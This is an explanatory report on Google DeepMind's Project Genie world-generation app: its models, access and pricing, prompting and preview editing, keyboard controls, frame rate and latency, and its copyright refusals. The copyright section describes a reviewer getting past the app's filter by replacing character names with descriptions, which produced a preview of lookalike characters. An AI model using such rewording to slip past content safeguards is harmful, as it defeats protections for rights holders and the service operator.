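# How Project Genie's world sketching, exploration and remixing modes work

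## What Project Genie is and which models it uses

Project Genie is an experimental web app from Google DeepMind. A user describes a place and a character, then steers the character through the place while an AI model generates the view. The app opened on 29 January 2026 to paying subscribers in the United States. At launch, each visit to a world lasted 60 seconds and ran at 720p and about 24 frames per second. Google divides the app into three modes. In world sketching, the user supplies text or image prompts and adjusts a preview picture. In world exploration, the user moves around the world. In world remixing, the user creates a new world by building on the prompts of an existing one.

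### What a world model is

The moving picture comes from a world model. *Project Genie* (Rivas, Breece and Chambers, 2026), Google's launch post for the app, defines this as a model that simulates how an environment behaves, predicting how it will change over time and how actions will affect it. The app is possible because the model predicts the effects of actions. It takes in what has happened so far and what the user is doing now, and outputs what the user should see next.

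In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, Shlomi Fruchter, who leads the development of Genie with Jack Parker-Holder, compared world models to language models. A language model acquires a representation of language by learning to predict the next word, and a world model acquires a representation of the world by learning to predict what happens next, given the sequence of actions that somebody or something performs in the environment. If a character bumps into a ball on the floor, the ball should start rolling, because that is what usually follows. The same applies to spilled water or the reflection in a mirror. Fruchter added that the model predicts only what happens next visually, although in principle a model could also predict how a thing feels or smells. (Sound arrived with Genie 4, the successor model, in autumn 2026.) Parker-Holder traced the popularity of the term "world model" to a 2018 paper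 by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, which he described as the first to train such a model on visual material.

Three older technologies produce pictures that can look much the same, and it is easy to mistake Project Genie for any of them.

A video generator such as Google's Veo turns a prompt into a finished clip. A world model cannot finish the clip in advance, because the next frame depends on which key the user presses. *Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025), the announcement of the model that ran Project Genie at launch, describes this as generally the harder technical problem, because inaccuracies tend to accumulate when a model builds an environment frame by frame.

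A game engine, the software underneath a video game, stores the shape and position of objects and applies rules that programmers have written. A wall behind the player is still there as data when the player looks away. World models instead generate video that adjusts to the user's commands, without constructing continuous 3D geometry, as TechSpot explains. A Genie world has no stored wall, so when the player turns back, the model has to generate the wall again to match what the player saw before. Genie also lacks an engine's programmed rules. Engadget's *Google's Project Genie lets you create your own 3D interactive worlds* points out that Genie 3 can simulate physical interactions but has no traditional game mechanics. A few months later, Engadget's *Project Genie adds Google Street View integration and goes live* went further, calling it "silly" to present the app as a game generator when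 it offers a limited 3D environment and a controllable camera attached to an avatar. That seems fair, though "3D" here can only describe how the result looks.

Static 3D scenes are the closest thing to Genie 3's worlds. Methods such as NeRFs and Gaussian splatting build an explicit 3D representation of a place that a visitor can view from many angles. According to Starling Lab (2026), a research lab at Stanford University, a splat scene takes its geometry and colour from dozens or hundreds of photographs or video frames of a real place, whereas Genie 3 can start from one image or a line of text. A splat is therefore closer to a record of the place, while Genie 3, given a single photograph of a street, has to generate whatever is round the corner. But things can happen in a Genie 3 world, whereas objects in a static scene stay where they were photographed. Parker-Holder and Fruchter call Genie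 3's worlds "far more dynamic and rich" than those of the older methods. This is the developers' own comparison, but the basic contrast follows from how the methods work.

### One world from start to finish

Google Labs, which hosts the app, offers a sample prompt with separate descriptions of an environment and a character. The environment is a photorealistic alpine meadow with wildflowers, a log cabin and three snowy peaks, and the character is a shiba inu. The user types these descriptions into the text fields, or starts from an image, and chooses a first-person or third-person view. The app then shows a preview image of the dog in the meadow, which the user can change. According to the app's help page, Google's *Get started with Project Genie*, the user then clicks "Next", and navigation starts automatically after a few moments. The user steers the dog from the keyboard for 60 seconds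 while a bar at the top of the screen tracks the remaining time. Afterward, the user can download a video of the walk, return to the meadow, reuse the prompts for a new creation, or remix them with, for example, a different animal or season.

According to Google, Project Genie's "revisit" option regenerates a world from the same prompts and can produce different results. A cabin, for example, may be in a different place the second time. Users can keep a recording of the original world, but they can't explore it again as it was.

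### What each model does

Rivas and colleagues describe Project Genie as "powered by Genie 3, Nano Banana Pro and Gemini". Google has explained the roles of Nano Banana Pro and Genie 3 fairly clearly, but Gemini's role much less clearly.

Nano Banana Pro, Google's model for generating and editing images, makes the preview image. McHugh-Johnson (2026), in *Create new worlds in Project Genie with these 4 tips*, a Google post of 3 March, says that the preview lets users see what their world and character will look like and how navigation will appear. Engadget reports that Genie 3 uses this picture as the source image for the world. In *Ask a Techspert*, Parker-Holder advised starting with an image, often one from Nano Banana, and adding text about how the scene behaves. With a photo of a dog on a beach, for example, the text might mention that the sea is choppy, since a still picture can't show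 how waves move.

Genie 3 is the world model that generates everything the user sees once navigation starts, frame by frame and in response to the controls. Google demonstrated two earlier versions in February and December 2024, and according to Starling Lab, it never released either to the public. Parker-Holder and Fruchter write that Genie 3 was the first in the series to allow real-time interaction.

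Genie 3, the model, and Project Genie, the app, are easy to confuse because of their names, but the app did not offer subscribers everything Google had demonstrated with the model in 2025 when it launched in January 2026. Google had announced that Genie 3 could keep a world consistent for a few minutes, while the app stopped after one minute. Google had also shown Genie 3 responding to "promptable events", which are changes to a running world that the user requests in text, such as a change in the weather. Rivas and colleagues list these among the capabilities the app did not yet include.

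The third component is Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose AI models. The launch post lists it but doesn't say which step it handles, and the passage on world sketching mentions only Nano Banana Pro. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind opens Project Genie to US Gemini subscribers* says world sketching uses both Gemini and Nano Banana Pro. This may well be right, but Google's post does not state it. The use of Gemini that Google did describe in early 2026 is optional and happens outside Project Genie, so it does not explain what Gemini did inside the launch version. McHugh-Johnson suggests that people who struggle with their prompts ask the separate Gemini app to rewrite them.

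Genie 4 uses Gemini models in two ways, according to Google DeepMind's *Genie 4*. Gemini Omni, which generates video from text, images or other video, grounds the simulation in how the real world looks and behaves. Other Gemini models interpret prompts, plan as the world changes, and supply reasoning that helps keep the simulation coherent. Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, names Gemini 3.8 Flash as the model that handles complex events. It breaks the main goal of a prompt into smaller steps, monitors the scene as Genie 4 generates it, and revises the steps if the user asks for something unplanned. These accounts of Genie 4 don't show that Gemini played the same part alongside Genie 3 in January.

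The preview remained after the world model changed. Google DeepMind's *How to create effective prompts with Genie*, a guide for Genie 4, still tells users to refine a text prompt until the preview looks right, but it does not name the model that generates the image.

### Dates, price and terms of access

Google announced Genie 3 on 5 August 2025. Parker-Holder and Fruchter described a limited research preview for a small group of academics and creators, and for the next several months these "trusted testers" were the people outside Google who could use it.

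Project Genie gave more people access on 29 January 2026. Users had to be in the United States, be at least 18 and subscribe to Google AI Ultra, the company's most expensive AI plan, which cost $250 a month according to Engadget. The business version of the plan did not qualify.

On 19 May 2026, *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View* (Rivas, Herbert and Segaran, 2026) announced a gradual worldwide rollout to eligible adult subscribers and an option to base a world on Street View photographs of places in the United States. At the same time, Google cut the top Ultra plan from $250 to $200 a month and introduced a $100 plan, also called AI Ultra, according to its round-up of subscription news from that month's I/O conference (Google, 2026). Only the $200 plan includes Project Genie. Some press coverage missed this distinction; Engadget, for example, reported that the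 app was going to all adult Ultra subscribers. Google's help page on Ultra benefits calls the $200 plan the "20x" plan because it grants 20 times the quota of the cheaper AI Pro plan in other Google products.

Generating worlds does not use subscribers' AI credits, which extend usage in some other Google tools. People without access can still view other people's worlds in the gallery, but they cannot create their own.

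Google announced Genie 4 on 27 October 2026 and again began with trusted testers, as Gangwar reported the following morning. This time the wait was about three weeks. On 18 November, Google opened the model to eligible Ultra subscribers through Project Genie (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). According to English extracts from the announcement on the Japanese news site らぼまる (2026, *Genie 4、Google AI Ultra対象ユーザーに提供開始*), AI Pro members could join a waitlist, and the update also upgraded Genie 3, so the older model remains part of the app. The update also added a "Project Genie agent", which Google describes as a helper for building the world a user has in mind.

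A day later, Google made Genie 4 available to developers through the Gemini API, which lets them call Google's models from their own software (*Genie 4 is now available on the Gemini API*, 2026). The model generates 720p worlds with sound. It is also available in Google AI Studio, a website for trying out Google's models. Project Genie remains the option for people who want the three modes in a finished app.

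### Why Google released it

Diego Rivas, a product manager at Google DeepMind, and colleagues wrote in January that Google was sharing the prototype "to better understand how people will use world models" in AI research and generative media. Rivas told The Verge, in an interview that Digitpatrox reposted, that Google wanted to "learn about new use cases that we hadn't thought about". Fruchter told The Verge that Project Genie was not yet a complete product that Google expected people to use every day.

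Google already had some uses in mind. Fruchter said in *Ask a Techspert* that early testers had been trying out ideas for games and that filmmakers wanted to test environments for their films. Parker-Holder imagined a teacher taking a class on a walk through ancient Rome, or a person safely learning what a firefighter's work is like.

For Google DeepMind's own research, the most important use of world models is training AI agents and robots. They could practise in simulated worlds, since learning by trial and error in the real world would be, in Parker-Holder's words, "dangerous and costly". Parker-Holder and Fruchter see this training as a step towards artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities as broad as a person's), and they had already put SIMA, an agent that pursues goals in virtual settings, into worlds generated by Genie 3. By May 2026, Google had also reported that Genie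 had helped the self-driving car company Waymo simulate road environments.

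## Sketching a world and a character

World sketching is everything the user does before the world starts to move, ending with approval of the preview image. Google's help page described the steps in October 2026, a few weeks before the version of the app with Genie 4 came out. Reviewers had described much the same steps in January, but the option to start from a real place wasn't added until May.

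### Waiting for a turn

The user signs in with a personal Google account and clicks "Create with Project Genie". When demand is high, the app puts users in a queue. Google tells them to watch the page for their turn, when they will have 30 seconds to create their world.

Google gives no reason for the limit, but scarce hardware is probably the cause. In *I built marshmallow castles in Google’s new AI world generator*, a hands-on test for TechCrunch, Bellan (2026) quotes Fruchter as saying that during a session "there's a chip somewhere that's only yours". If the app reserves that chip as soon as the user's turn comes, nobody else can use it while the user decides what to type.

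It is also unclear what has to happen within the 30 seconds. Read literally, the limit covers the whole sketch, including the text, the viewpoint and any changes to the preview. Someone who types 40 words a minute would use all of that time to write 20 words, leaving none to check the preview. Bellan made several worlds in January, and edited previews along the way, without mentioning a countdown, so the limit may apply only to people who come out of a queue, or only to the first step. To be safe, users can spend the wait writing both descriptions in another document, ready to paste, and choosing the photo and viewpoint.

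### Describing the environment and the character

The app has one text field for the environment and another for the character. McHugh-Johnson recommends describing the environment specifically, such as a lush or wintry forest, or a bustling or empty city. The user can add buildings, objects and weather, and should also choose an overall look, such as photorealistic, cartoon or video game.

The user steers the character, which doesn't have to be a person or an animal. McHugh-Johnson's examples include a tiny blue giraffe and a giant pixelated doll. Users also describe the character's movement in the character field. In their launch post, Rivas and colleagues said people could explore worlds by walking, riding, flying or driving, but the steps on the help page include no separate setting for this. A user who wants to fly therefore has to ask for a character that flies. The description can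 also include effects, such as a puff of smoke each time the character hops.

McHugh-Johnson found that "short, declarative statements work best". A prompt can still follow the advice to give plenty of detail if it consists of several short sentences that each name one thing. A hypothetical prompt such as "Snow covers the roofs. The street is empty." is likely to work better than a long sentence about a town's loneliness in winter. Google doesn't explain why, but it seems reasonable that an image model can depict snow and roofs more easily than loneliness. In the same tip, McHugh-Johnson recommends setting the mood through sensory details.

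Prompts should also be in English where possible. The website is available in 37 languages, but Google Labs warns that output quality may vary with a prompt's language and complexity.

Visual style can make a large difference. Bellan got good results from watercolour, anime and classic cartoon styles, and from a claymation castle made of marshmallow with a river of chocolate sauce. Photorealistic and cinematic prompts tended to fail, often producing something that looked like a video game. On its help page, Google also suggests trying a more game-like version if a character in a realistic scene is hard to control. A beginner is therefore probably better off with a stylised world, even though Google's own sample prompt describes a photorealistic meadow. However, Bellan tested the January version of Genie 3, and Google has since upgraded the model.

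Users who don't have a world in mind can click "Roll the dice" for a surprise one. At launch, Google described a similar randomizer icon as a way to find ready-made worlds for inspiration.

### Starting from an image

Users can also start from an image, either a photo or a picture made with an image generator. The launch post and McHugh-Johnson both describe this option. The help page doesn't include it in its list of steps, but its troubleshooting advice refers to uploaded photos. Users can also enter text with the image. McHugh-Johnson suggests using it to make a scene dark and stormy, for example, or to turn everything in it into a slimy substance.

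An image is the better starting point when a particular appearance matters, because nobody can describe a child's favourite stuffed rabbit in three sentences precisely enough for a model to draw that exact rabbit. Text is better for things that don't exist and so can't be photographed. It is also needed for anything that moves, as Parker-Holder's advice about the dog and the choppy sea illustrates.

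McHugh-Johnson tells users to pick a photo with the character in the centre of the frame and enough background visible to define the environment. Google's help page also recommends centring the character, in its advice for people who can't control theirs, and adds that the character should be "prominent". This is probably because the model has to treat one object in the picture as the thing that the keys move, and a large object in the middle is easy to identify. But if a toy fills the whole frame, the model has almost no information about the room around it.

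Bellan's two experiments with photos fit this advice. Bellan first uploaded a picture of an office and asked for a world exactly like it. The result had the office's wooden desk, plants and grey couch, but in a different layout, and it looked "sterile, digital, not lifelike". A photo of a desk with a stuffed toy on it worked much better. Project Genie animated the toy, which moved around the desk, and other objects sometimes reacted as it went past. The toy was an obvious character, and the office doesn't seem to have had one. Two photos can't establish that this made the difference, and the office test was also harder because Bellan wanted an exact copy. Still, Project Genie seems better at animating a character from a photo than at reproducing a room.

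Users may want to check a photo for confidential details before uploading it. According to Google Labs, trained reviewers look at people's interactions with its tools, and Google keeps the reviewed material for up to 18 months, separately from the user's account. Automated tools help remove details such as email addresses and phone numbers, but Google Labs still advises against entering anything confidential. A photo of an office can easily show a whiteboard or a computer screen. Turning off the history in a tool's library stops Google from sending future interactions to reviewers.

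### Starting from a real place

Since 19 May 2026, users have also been able to start from Google Street View, the street-level photographs in Google Maps. In their May announcement, Rivas and colleagues explain that the user taps a Maps pin, chooses a place in the United States and can pick a ready-made style such as "Desert Sands" or "Stone Age". The user then describes a character as usual. With the "Ocean World" style, for example, a diver can swim among schools of fish around the Golden Gate Bridge.

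Google calls the underlying technology "Maps Imagery Grounding". Grounding means tying what the model generates to real data, in this case Street View photographs. Google ties only the world's starting location to those photographs, so the opening view should resemble the real place, but the streets beyond it may not. A tourist couldn't rely on such a world to learn the way from a hotel to a station.

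The styles take a world further from the photographs. Google suggests applying "B&W film" to the Fort Worth Stockyards in Texas to see what the district might have looked like in the 1920s, with saloons, vintage cars and trading posts. Nothing in Google's description suggests that the model uses historical records of the Stockyards.

Google said in May that it planned to add more places over time. In October, the help page still listed only US locations.

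The November update added another way to start from a real place. AlternativeTo's *Google opens Project Genie with Genie 4 for AI Ultra users* (2026) lists "panorama grounding" among the new features of Genie 3. A 360-degree panorama records the view in every direction from a single spot. A user who starts from a panorama of a town square should be able to turn all the way round and see something close to the real square, although the model still has to generate anything hidden behind the buildings. The article doesn't list the feature for Genie 4, so users presumably have to select the older model to start from a panorama.

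### Choosing first or third person

The user then clicks either first-person or third-person view. First person shows the world through the character's eyes. Third person shows the character from outside, which McHugh-Johnson describes as watching from above.

Third person is the obvious choice when the character is the main attraction, since a user who describes a tiny blue giraffe probably wants to see it. Third person also shows effects that first person would hide, such as a puff of smoke behind the character.

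First person works well when the place matters more than the character. No figure blocks the middle of the picture, and the user needs to say little about the character's appearance, although describing how it moves may still help. First person also seems the natural choice for a photo of an empty room or street, which has no character to put in the centre.

Google's help page lists choosing a viewpoint before editing the preview. This order makes sense because the character appears only in third-person previews, so a user who changes the viewpoint after editing may need a different image.

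### Editing the preview image

Once the preview appears, the user can accept it, alter it with the Add, Change and Remove commands, or go back and modify the prompt. An edit is simpler when one thing is wrong in an otherwise good picture, such as an unwanted car in a medieval street. If the whole street looks modern, rewriting the prompt is probably quicker.

Bellan found that most edits worked, but the image model occasionally produced purple hair when asked for green. Checking the picture after every change is worthwhile because the user can fix a mistake with one more edit before selecting "Next". After that, fixing it means generating a new world, which may differ from the old one in other ways too.

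Because the world model starts from this picture, the preview largely determines how the world looks when navigation begins. It fixes the colours and visual style, the position of the character, the arrangement of the objects in view, and the angle from which the user sees them. (Google warns that the world may still depart from the image.)

A still picture can't determine how anything moves. A preview of a horse doesn't show whether the horse will trot or gallop, or whether the trees behind it will sway. It also doesn't show whether a stone wall that looks solid will stop the horse, which the user can find out only by riding into it. The model has to generate whatever lies beyond the picture's edges as the user moves.

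The text prompt probably continues to matter after the preview is finished. Google encourages users to describe how a character flies or rolls, which would be pointless if only the picture reached the world model. If a user adds something important to the picture, such as a bridge, it probably helps to mention it in the text as well.

### An example: a goldfish on a coral reef

McHugh-Johnson gives "an underwater scene with lots of coral" as a sample environment and a goldfish as its character. The table follows this example through every step. Only those two descriptions come from Google. Everything marked "illustrative" is invented to show how a user might build on them.

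| Step | What the user enters or sees | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Environment | An underwater scene with lots of coral. | Google's example |
| More about the environment | The water is clear and shallow. Pale sand covers the seabed. It looks like a hand-painted cartoon. | Illustrative |
| Character | A goldfish. | Google's example |
| More about the character | It swims with quick flicks of its tail. A trail of bubbles follows it. | Illustrative |
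| Viewpoint | Third person | Illustrative |
| Preview | The goldfish is in the centre, seen from behind. An unbroken wall of coral stands in front of it. | Illustrative |
| Edit | Change: open a sandy channel through the middle of the coral. | Illustrative |
| Generate | The user checks the new preview and clicks "Next". | Google's procedure |

The added sentences follow Google's advice. The environment now has a setting, a surface and a visual style of a kind that worked well for Bellan. The character has a way of moving and an effect that trails it. The bubbles are also a reason to choose third person, because in first person the user would see the reef from a fish's height but not the goldfish or its bubbles.

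The preview in this example is attractive, but the goldfish has nowhere obvious to go. A channel through the coral would give the user a route to follow from the start. It is worth adding to the picture, because the picture determines how the coral is arranged.

Even the corrected preview doesn't show whether the tail will flick, whether the bubbles will rise, or whether the goldfish will bump into the coral or pass through it. It also doesn't show where the channel leads. A user who cares about that could add another sentence to the environment, such as "The channel leads to a sunken ship" (again illustrative), but a ship might not appear.

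The example also shows how tight the 30-second limit could be. A person typing 40 words a minute could enter Google's two short descriptions, nine words in total, in about 14 seconds. The full version has 40 words and would take a minute, not counting the edit, so after waiting in the queue, a user would realistically have to paste it in.

The user could set the same swim in a real place by choosing the Golden Gate Bridge and the "Ocean World" style and entering only the goldfish as text. The goldfish is this report's example, replacing the diver in Google's own demonstration of that scene.

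### Creating a world with the Project Genie agent

The Project Genie agent, part of the November 2026 update that Rivas and Kumar announced, offers an alternative to working through the fields alone. AlternativeTo describes it as a "conversational creation agent", which lets a user develop a world by talking about it. It can also help people rework existing worlds.

The agent is probably most useful to people who know what they want but find prompts hard to write. They no longer need to take their prompts to the separate Gemini app for rewriting. It also suits people whose ideas are still vague. Somebody who wants "something underwater" can settle on the reef and the goldfish while working with the agent, whereas the two text fields are designed for users who have already chosen a place and a character.

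The earlier advice remains useful, because someone using an agent still has to decide what the world contains, how the character moves and which viewpoint to take. If they mention none of these, the agent chooses for them.

### Why Project Genie refuses some requests

Google's help page gives three examples of why a world may fail to generate. The first is that the request may violate Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy. Rewriting the prompt won't help with the other two. Too many people may be generating worlds at once, in which case Google advises users to keep trying or come back later. Or the user may have picked an unsupported location, either outside the United States or ruled out by Google's Street View Imagery Policy.

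The content rules forbid users from knowingly generating harmful, illegal or inappropriate material. Bellan couldn't generate anything resembling nudity, for instance. Google Labs says it may suspend an account after repeated violations, so it is unwise to keep testing the limits.

Google also mentions precautions to protect minors that apply to uploaded photos of people, but it doesn't specify which photos the app accepts. The app may refuse a family snapshot, and a picture of a child's toy is a safer choice than a picture of the child. Google asks users to send feedback if they are blocked unexpectedly.

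Copyright doesn't appear by name among the help page's reasons, yet the refusals that reviewers have documented in most detail all involve well-known characters.

### Disney, Nintendo and copyright

These refusals follow a dispute that began before Project Genie opened. On 10 December 2025, Disney sent Google a cease-and-desist letter. According to Axios' *Disney sends cease-and-desist to Google, alleging copyright infringement* (2025), Disney alleged that Google had used Disney's works without payment to train and develop generative AI models. Disney's lawyer wrote that the company had raised its concerns for months and that Google had refused to adopt protective measures its competitors were already using.

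Google replied that it had a "longstanding and mutually beneficial relationship" with Disney. It said it used public data from the open web to build its AI, and pointed to tools such as YouTube's Content ID that give copyright holders control over their material. The letter concerned Google's AI services in general and came seven weeks before Project Genie opened.

Google took down dozens of AI-generated videos of Mickey Mouse and other Disney characters, according to TheWrap's *Google Pulls AI Disney Videos After Cease-and-Desist Letter*. Gemini and Nano Banana also stopped producing pictures of Disney characters. People who asked for them received a message about "concerns from third-party content providers", according to TechRadar's *Disney just shut down AI image prompts for its characters*.

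Project Genie had similar restrictions when it launched. Bellan couldn't create worlds that came close to Disney's material, and the app also refused mermaids exploring underwater fantasy lands and ice queens in wintry castles. Disney doesn't own mermaids or ice queens, but it made *The Little Mermaid* and *Frozen*, and a strict filter might well block anything that resembles them. Even a generic idea can therefore trigger a copyright block. A clownfish might likewise be a riskier choice for the coral reef than a goldfish, though that is only a guess.

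Project Genie was much less restrictive with Nintendo's characters. In The Verge's *Google’s AI helped me make bad Nintendo knockoffs*, Jay Peters described generating imitations of *Super Mario 64*, *Metroid Prime* and *The Legend of Zelda: Breath of the Wild* in the week of the launch. In the *Zelda* imitation, the hero, Link, opened a paraglider, as he does in the original game, and a second Link briefly appeared.

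Peters had less success with *Kingdom Hearts*, a game series that features Disney characters. Project Genie wouldn't generate a world from a prompt that named Donald, Goofy, Jack Skellington and Cloud Strife. When Peters replaced the names with descriptions, the app produced a preview image with "dead ringers" for the characters but blocked him from turning it into a world.

This suggests that the app checks a request at more than one point, because leaving out the names was enough to get a preview but not a world. A finished preview therefore doesn't mean that the app has approved the request.

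The Verge asked Google why Peters could generate worlds with Nintendo characters. Rivas replied that Project Genie was a research prototype "designed to follow prompts a user provides" and that Google was monitoring it closely and listening to feedback. Rivas's reply doesn't explain why the app accepted the Nintendo prompts and rejected the Disney ones. Disney's letter is the most plausible explanation, since Google had already restricted Disney characters in its image tools, but Google hasn't confirmed it.

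Shortly before The Verge published its article, Project Genie stopped generating worlds based on *Super Mario 64*, citing the "interests of third-party content providers". TechRadar quoted a message about Disney with almost the same wording. *Google Project Genie lets you create interactive worlds* (Whitwam, 2026, Ars Technica) reported that "some of those prompts" no longer worked. This might suggest a wider block on Nintendo games, but The Verge named only *Super Mario 64*.

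Rivas also told The Verge that Google had trained Genie 3 "primarily on publicly available data from the web". Peters thought this might explain the paraglider. There must be many videos of people jumping and then gliding in *Breath of the Wild*, and a model that learns to predict the next frame could have learned that one follows the other. Nintendo Life's *Google's 'Project Genie' Is Basically A Massive Plagiarism Tool* (2026) stated that Google had trained the model on YouTube footage, mostly without permission. Rivas's statement neither confirms nor rules this out, because anyone can view publicly available material, whether or not its owners agreed to its use in training.

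PC Gamer reported that the developer Rami Ismail had jokingly copied Nintendo's legal department into a post about the clips. ScreenHub's *Google’s Project Genie AI game creation tool is already sparking copyright takedowns* found that users were sharing clips with Mario, Link and Sega's Shadow the Hedgehog on social media, and that copyright holders were having some of them removed. A user who gets a famous character past the app's filters may therefore still lose the video after posting it. The blocks that Peters and Bellan ran into show that Project Genie had some safeguards against copying, although these clearly had large gaps. ScreenHub went too far in concluding that it had no specific safeguards.

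## Keyboard controls, picture quality and session length

Once the world starts to move, the user steers from the keyboard and has a limited time to explore.

### What each key does

According to Google's help page, W, A, S and D move the character through the world, the spacebar makes it jump or ascend, and the arrow keys turn the camera. Google doesn't specify which direction each letter key moves the character, but TechSpot says the controls mimic standard PC navigation keys. In most PC games, W moves forward, S moves back, and A and D move left and right.

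Moving and looking have separate controls, so a user with their left hand on the letter keys and their right hand on the arrow keys should be able to keep the dog trotting through the meadow while turning the camera towards the cabin.

The same few keys have to work for every character. The sample worlds from Google Labs include a dog, a roadster, a parrot, a surfboard and a cat riding on a robot vacuum cleaner. The world model has to predict what W does for each of these, because no programmer has decided it. The table shows what a user could reasonably expect from three of Google's characters. Only the second column comes from Google's instructions.

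| Keys | Google's description | Dog | Roadster | Parrot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W, A, S, D | Move through the world | Walk or run | Drive and steer | Fly forward or turn |
| Spacebar | Jump or ascend | Jump | Unclear, perhaps a hop | Climb |
| Arrow keys | Turn the camera | Look around | Look around | Look around |

Google's list of controls leaves out some actions. A parrot can climb with the spacebar, but no key is listed for descending. The user presumably has to stop climbing and let the bird sink, or point the camera at the ground and fly forward. One of Google Labs' sample prompts describes a walking cardboard box with an "action command" that makes it head-butt objects, but the help page lists no action key. The spacebar is the most likely candidate, although it normally controls jumping, which the box can also do.

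Users can describe a character's handling in the prompt. Google's description of the dog includes "highly responsive controls", and its description of the roadster includes "high-speed off-road handling". Such phrases may affect how a character moves once the model receives a key press, but they can't make the key press arrive sooner.

### Mouse, touchscreen and gamepad

Google has published nothing to suggest that a mouse, touchscreen or gamepad could steer a character at launch or can now. Bellan and The Verge described the same keyboard controls in January 2026, and the help page still listed only those in October. In November, the Chinese news outlet Phoenix Tech summarised Google DeepMind's guidance for developers using Genie 4, and its summary described real-time keyboard control and typed instructions that change the world. Google hasn't expressly ruled out other devices, and users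 still need a mouse or touchpad to click the app's buttons.

Phones are poorly suited to Project Genie because a user would probably have to attach a keyboard, and because Genie 4 produces only a wide 16:9 picture, which would fill just a strip across an upright phone.

Programs that convert a gamepad's signals into key presses might work with Project Genie. They would make the controls more comfortable for some people but no more precise, because the app would still receive ordinary key presses.

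### Steering with keys that are either on or off

A keyboard key registers only whether it is pressed, while a gamepad's analogue stick registers how far and at what angle the player pushes it. In many games, pushing the stick halfway makes a character walk and pushing it all the way makes the character run. A player can't signal that difference with the W key, so the character's pace has to come from its description or the model's prediction. Four movement keys also give at most eight directions, and only if the model accepts two keys at once.

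The A key can't turn a steering wheel slightly, as a gentle bend requires. This matters a lot to a driver but hardly at all to someone walking across a meadow. Players of older racing games solved the problem by tapping the key repeatedly. Tapping works when the player sees the result of each tap almost at once. If the result comes late, the player taps again too soon, turns too far and has to correct in the other direction.

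Bellan's experience fits this pattern. Walking across a room to a doorway often became "a chaotic zigzagging exercise". But the keyboard wasn't the only cause. Bellan doesn't normally play games, and keys often did nothing or sent the character the wrong way, which a gamepad wouldn't necessarily have prevented.

Jay Peters had similar trouble in The Verge's test of "Backyard Racetrack", a world that Google designed. Peters enjoyed having a track to follow but took the corners badly, and partly blamed the delay.

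Users who design their own worlds can allow for these limits. Rolling a ball across open snow takes little precision, while the narrow mountain path and floating rings in Google's sample worlds take much more. A parrot that misses a ring may not have time to go back and try again.

### What 720p at 24 frames per second means

A 720p picture is 1,280 pixels wide and 720 pixels high. Before compression, each pixel normally takes 24 bits of data, eight each for red, green and blue. The frame rate is also 24 per second, but the two numbers are unrelated.

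| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels in each frame | 1,280 × 720 | 921,600 |
| Time available for each frame | 1 second ÷ 24 | about 41.7 milliseconds |
| Pixels per second | 921,600 × 24 | about 22.1 million |
| Data per second before compression | 22.1 million × 24 bits | about 531 megabits |
| Frames in a 60-second session | 24 × 60 | 1,440 |

Few home internet connections could carry 531 megabits per second without interruption, and an uncompressed one-minute session would take up about 4 gigabytes, so Google has to compress the video before sending it. Google hasn't published the compressed bitrate, but a stream at 5 megabits per second, for example, would carry less than 1% of the original data.

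The 41.7-millisecond limit is harder for the world model to meet because it can't prepare frames far ahead when they depend on which keys the user presses. Whitwam points out that video generators such as Veo and OpenAI's Sora take a few seconds to create even a short clip. Genie 3 has to produce 24 frames every second for the whole session.

### Why some sources give 20–24 frames per second

Sources differ slightly on Genie 3's frame rate. Parker-Holder and Fruchter give "a consistent 24 frames per second" in the abstract of a keynote at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference. Whitwam and The Verge say about 24, and Gadget Review's *How Google’s Project Genie Just Turned a Single Sentence Into a Playable* gives 20–24.

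The simplest explanation is that Genie 3's target is 24 frames per second and it sometimes drops to about 20, which would make "consistent" a slight overstatement. The difference is small, since each picture stays on the screen for 50 milliseconds at 20 frames per second instead of 41.7 at 24. Genie 4 also runs at 24, according to Phoenix Tech's summary of Google DeepMind's guidance, and developers can't choose another rate.

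Even 24 frames per second is low for a game. remio, a software company's blog, calls it the standard for cinema but the bare minimum for a playable game, with 30 as the usual floor and 60 as the target. A game at 60 frames per second shows a new picture every 16.7 milliseconds. Thomas Smith of Fast Company criticised the limit of 24, according to Wikiwand's copy of the Wikipedia article *Project Genie (website)*.

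The difference between 24 and 60 frames per second is easiest to see when the camera turns. If the picture covers 90 degrees of the scene and the user turns 90 degrees in one second, a tree moves roughly 53 pixels with each frame at 24 frames per second, and about 21 pixels at 60. Film-makers can avoid fast turns or let them blur, but Project Genie's users control the camera themselves.

Raising the resolution and frame rate would take much more computation. A 1080p picture at 60 frames per second has 5.6 times as many pixels per second as Project Genie's. remio warns that 1080p or 60 frames per second would "exponentially" increase the delay. The pixel count alone doesn't support that claim, although the model's computation might grow faster than the number of pixels. Genie 4 has the same resolution and frame rate as Genie 3, which suggests that generating the extra pixels is still difficult.

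### Why the controls feel slow

Latency is the delay between pressing a key and seeing its effect. People often confuse it with a low frame rate because both make a game unpleasant to control, but the two are separate. A live television broadcast, for example, can be perfectly smooth and still reach the viewer several seconds after the event.

In Project Genie, a key press travels over the internet to a data centre, where the world model generates a frame that takes the key into account. The server compresses the frame and sends it back to the user's browser, which decodes and displays it. Each step adds to the delay between pressing a key and seeing its effect.

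Google hasn't published a figure for each step, but it has given developers a total for Genie 4. Phoenix Tech, citing press coverage of Google DeepMind's implementation guide, reports that the picture responds to a key press in about 0.2 to 0.5 seconds on a fast connection. That is about 5 to 12 frames at 24 frames per second. The frame rate explains only a small part of this delay. A key press that just misses the start of one frame waits at most 41.7 milliseconds for the next. At 60 frames per second it would wait at most 16.7 milliseconds, so most of the delay would remain if nothing else changed.

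Control delay matters more when the character moves faster. In half a second, a person walking at 1.5 metres per second covers 75 centimetres, while a car travelling at 20 metres per second covers 10 metres, enough to leave the road before the steering takes effect.

Distance from the data centre adds to the delay. According to the same guidance, stuttering is obvious when a signal takes more than 150 milliseconds to reach the server and return. Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second, so a round trip to a data centre 10,000 kilometres away takes at least 100 milliseconds, plus any delay from network equipment. Google serves Genie 4 to developers only from data centres in the United States. It hasn't said whether the app uses the same ones. If it does, the controls will respond more slowly for subscribers in Asia or Australia than for those in the United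 States.

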